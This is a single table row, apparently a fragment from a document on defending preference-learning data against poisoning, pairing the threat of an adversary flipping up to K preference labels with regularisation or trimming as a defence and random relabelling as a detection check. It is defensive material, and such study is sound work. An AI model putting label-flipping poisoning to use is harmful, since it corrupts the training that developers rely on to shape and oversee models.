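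| Flip up to K preference labels | Regularisation, with trimming if high-scoring flips are the main concern | Relabelling a random sample points to more than K flips |
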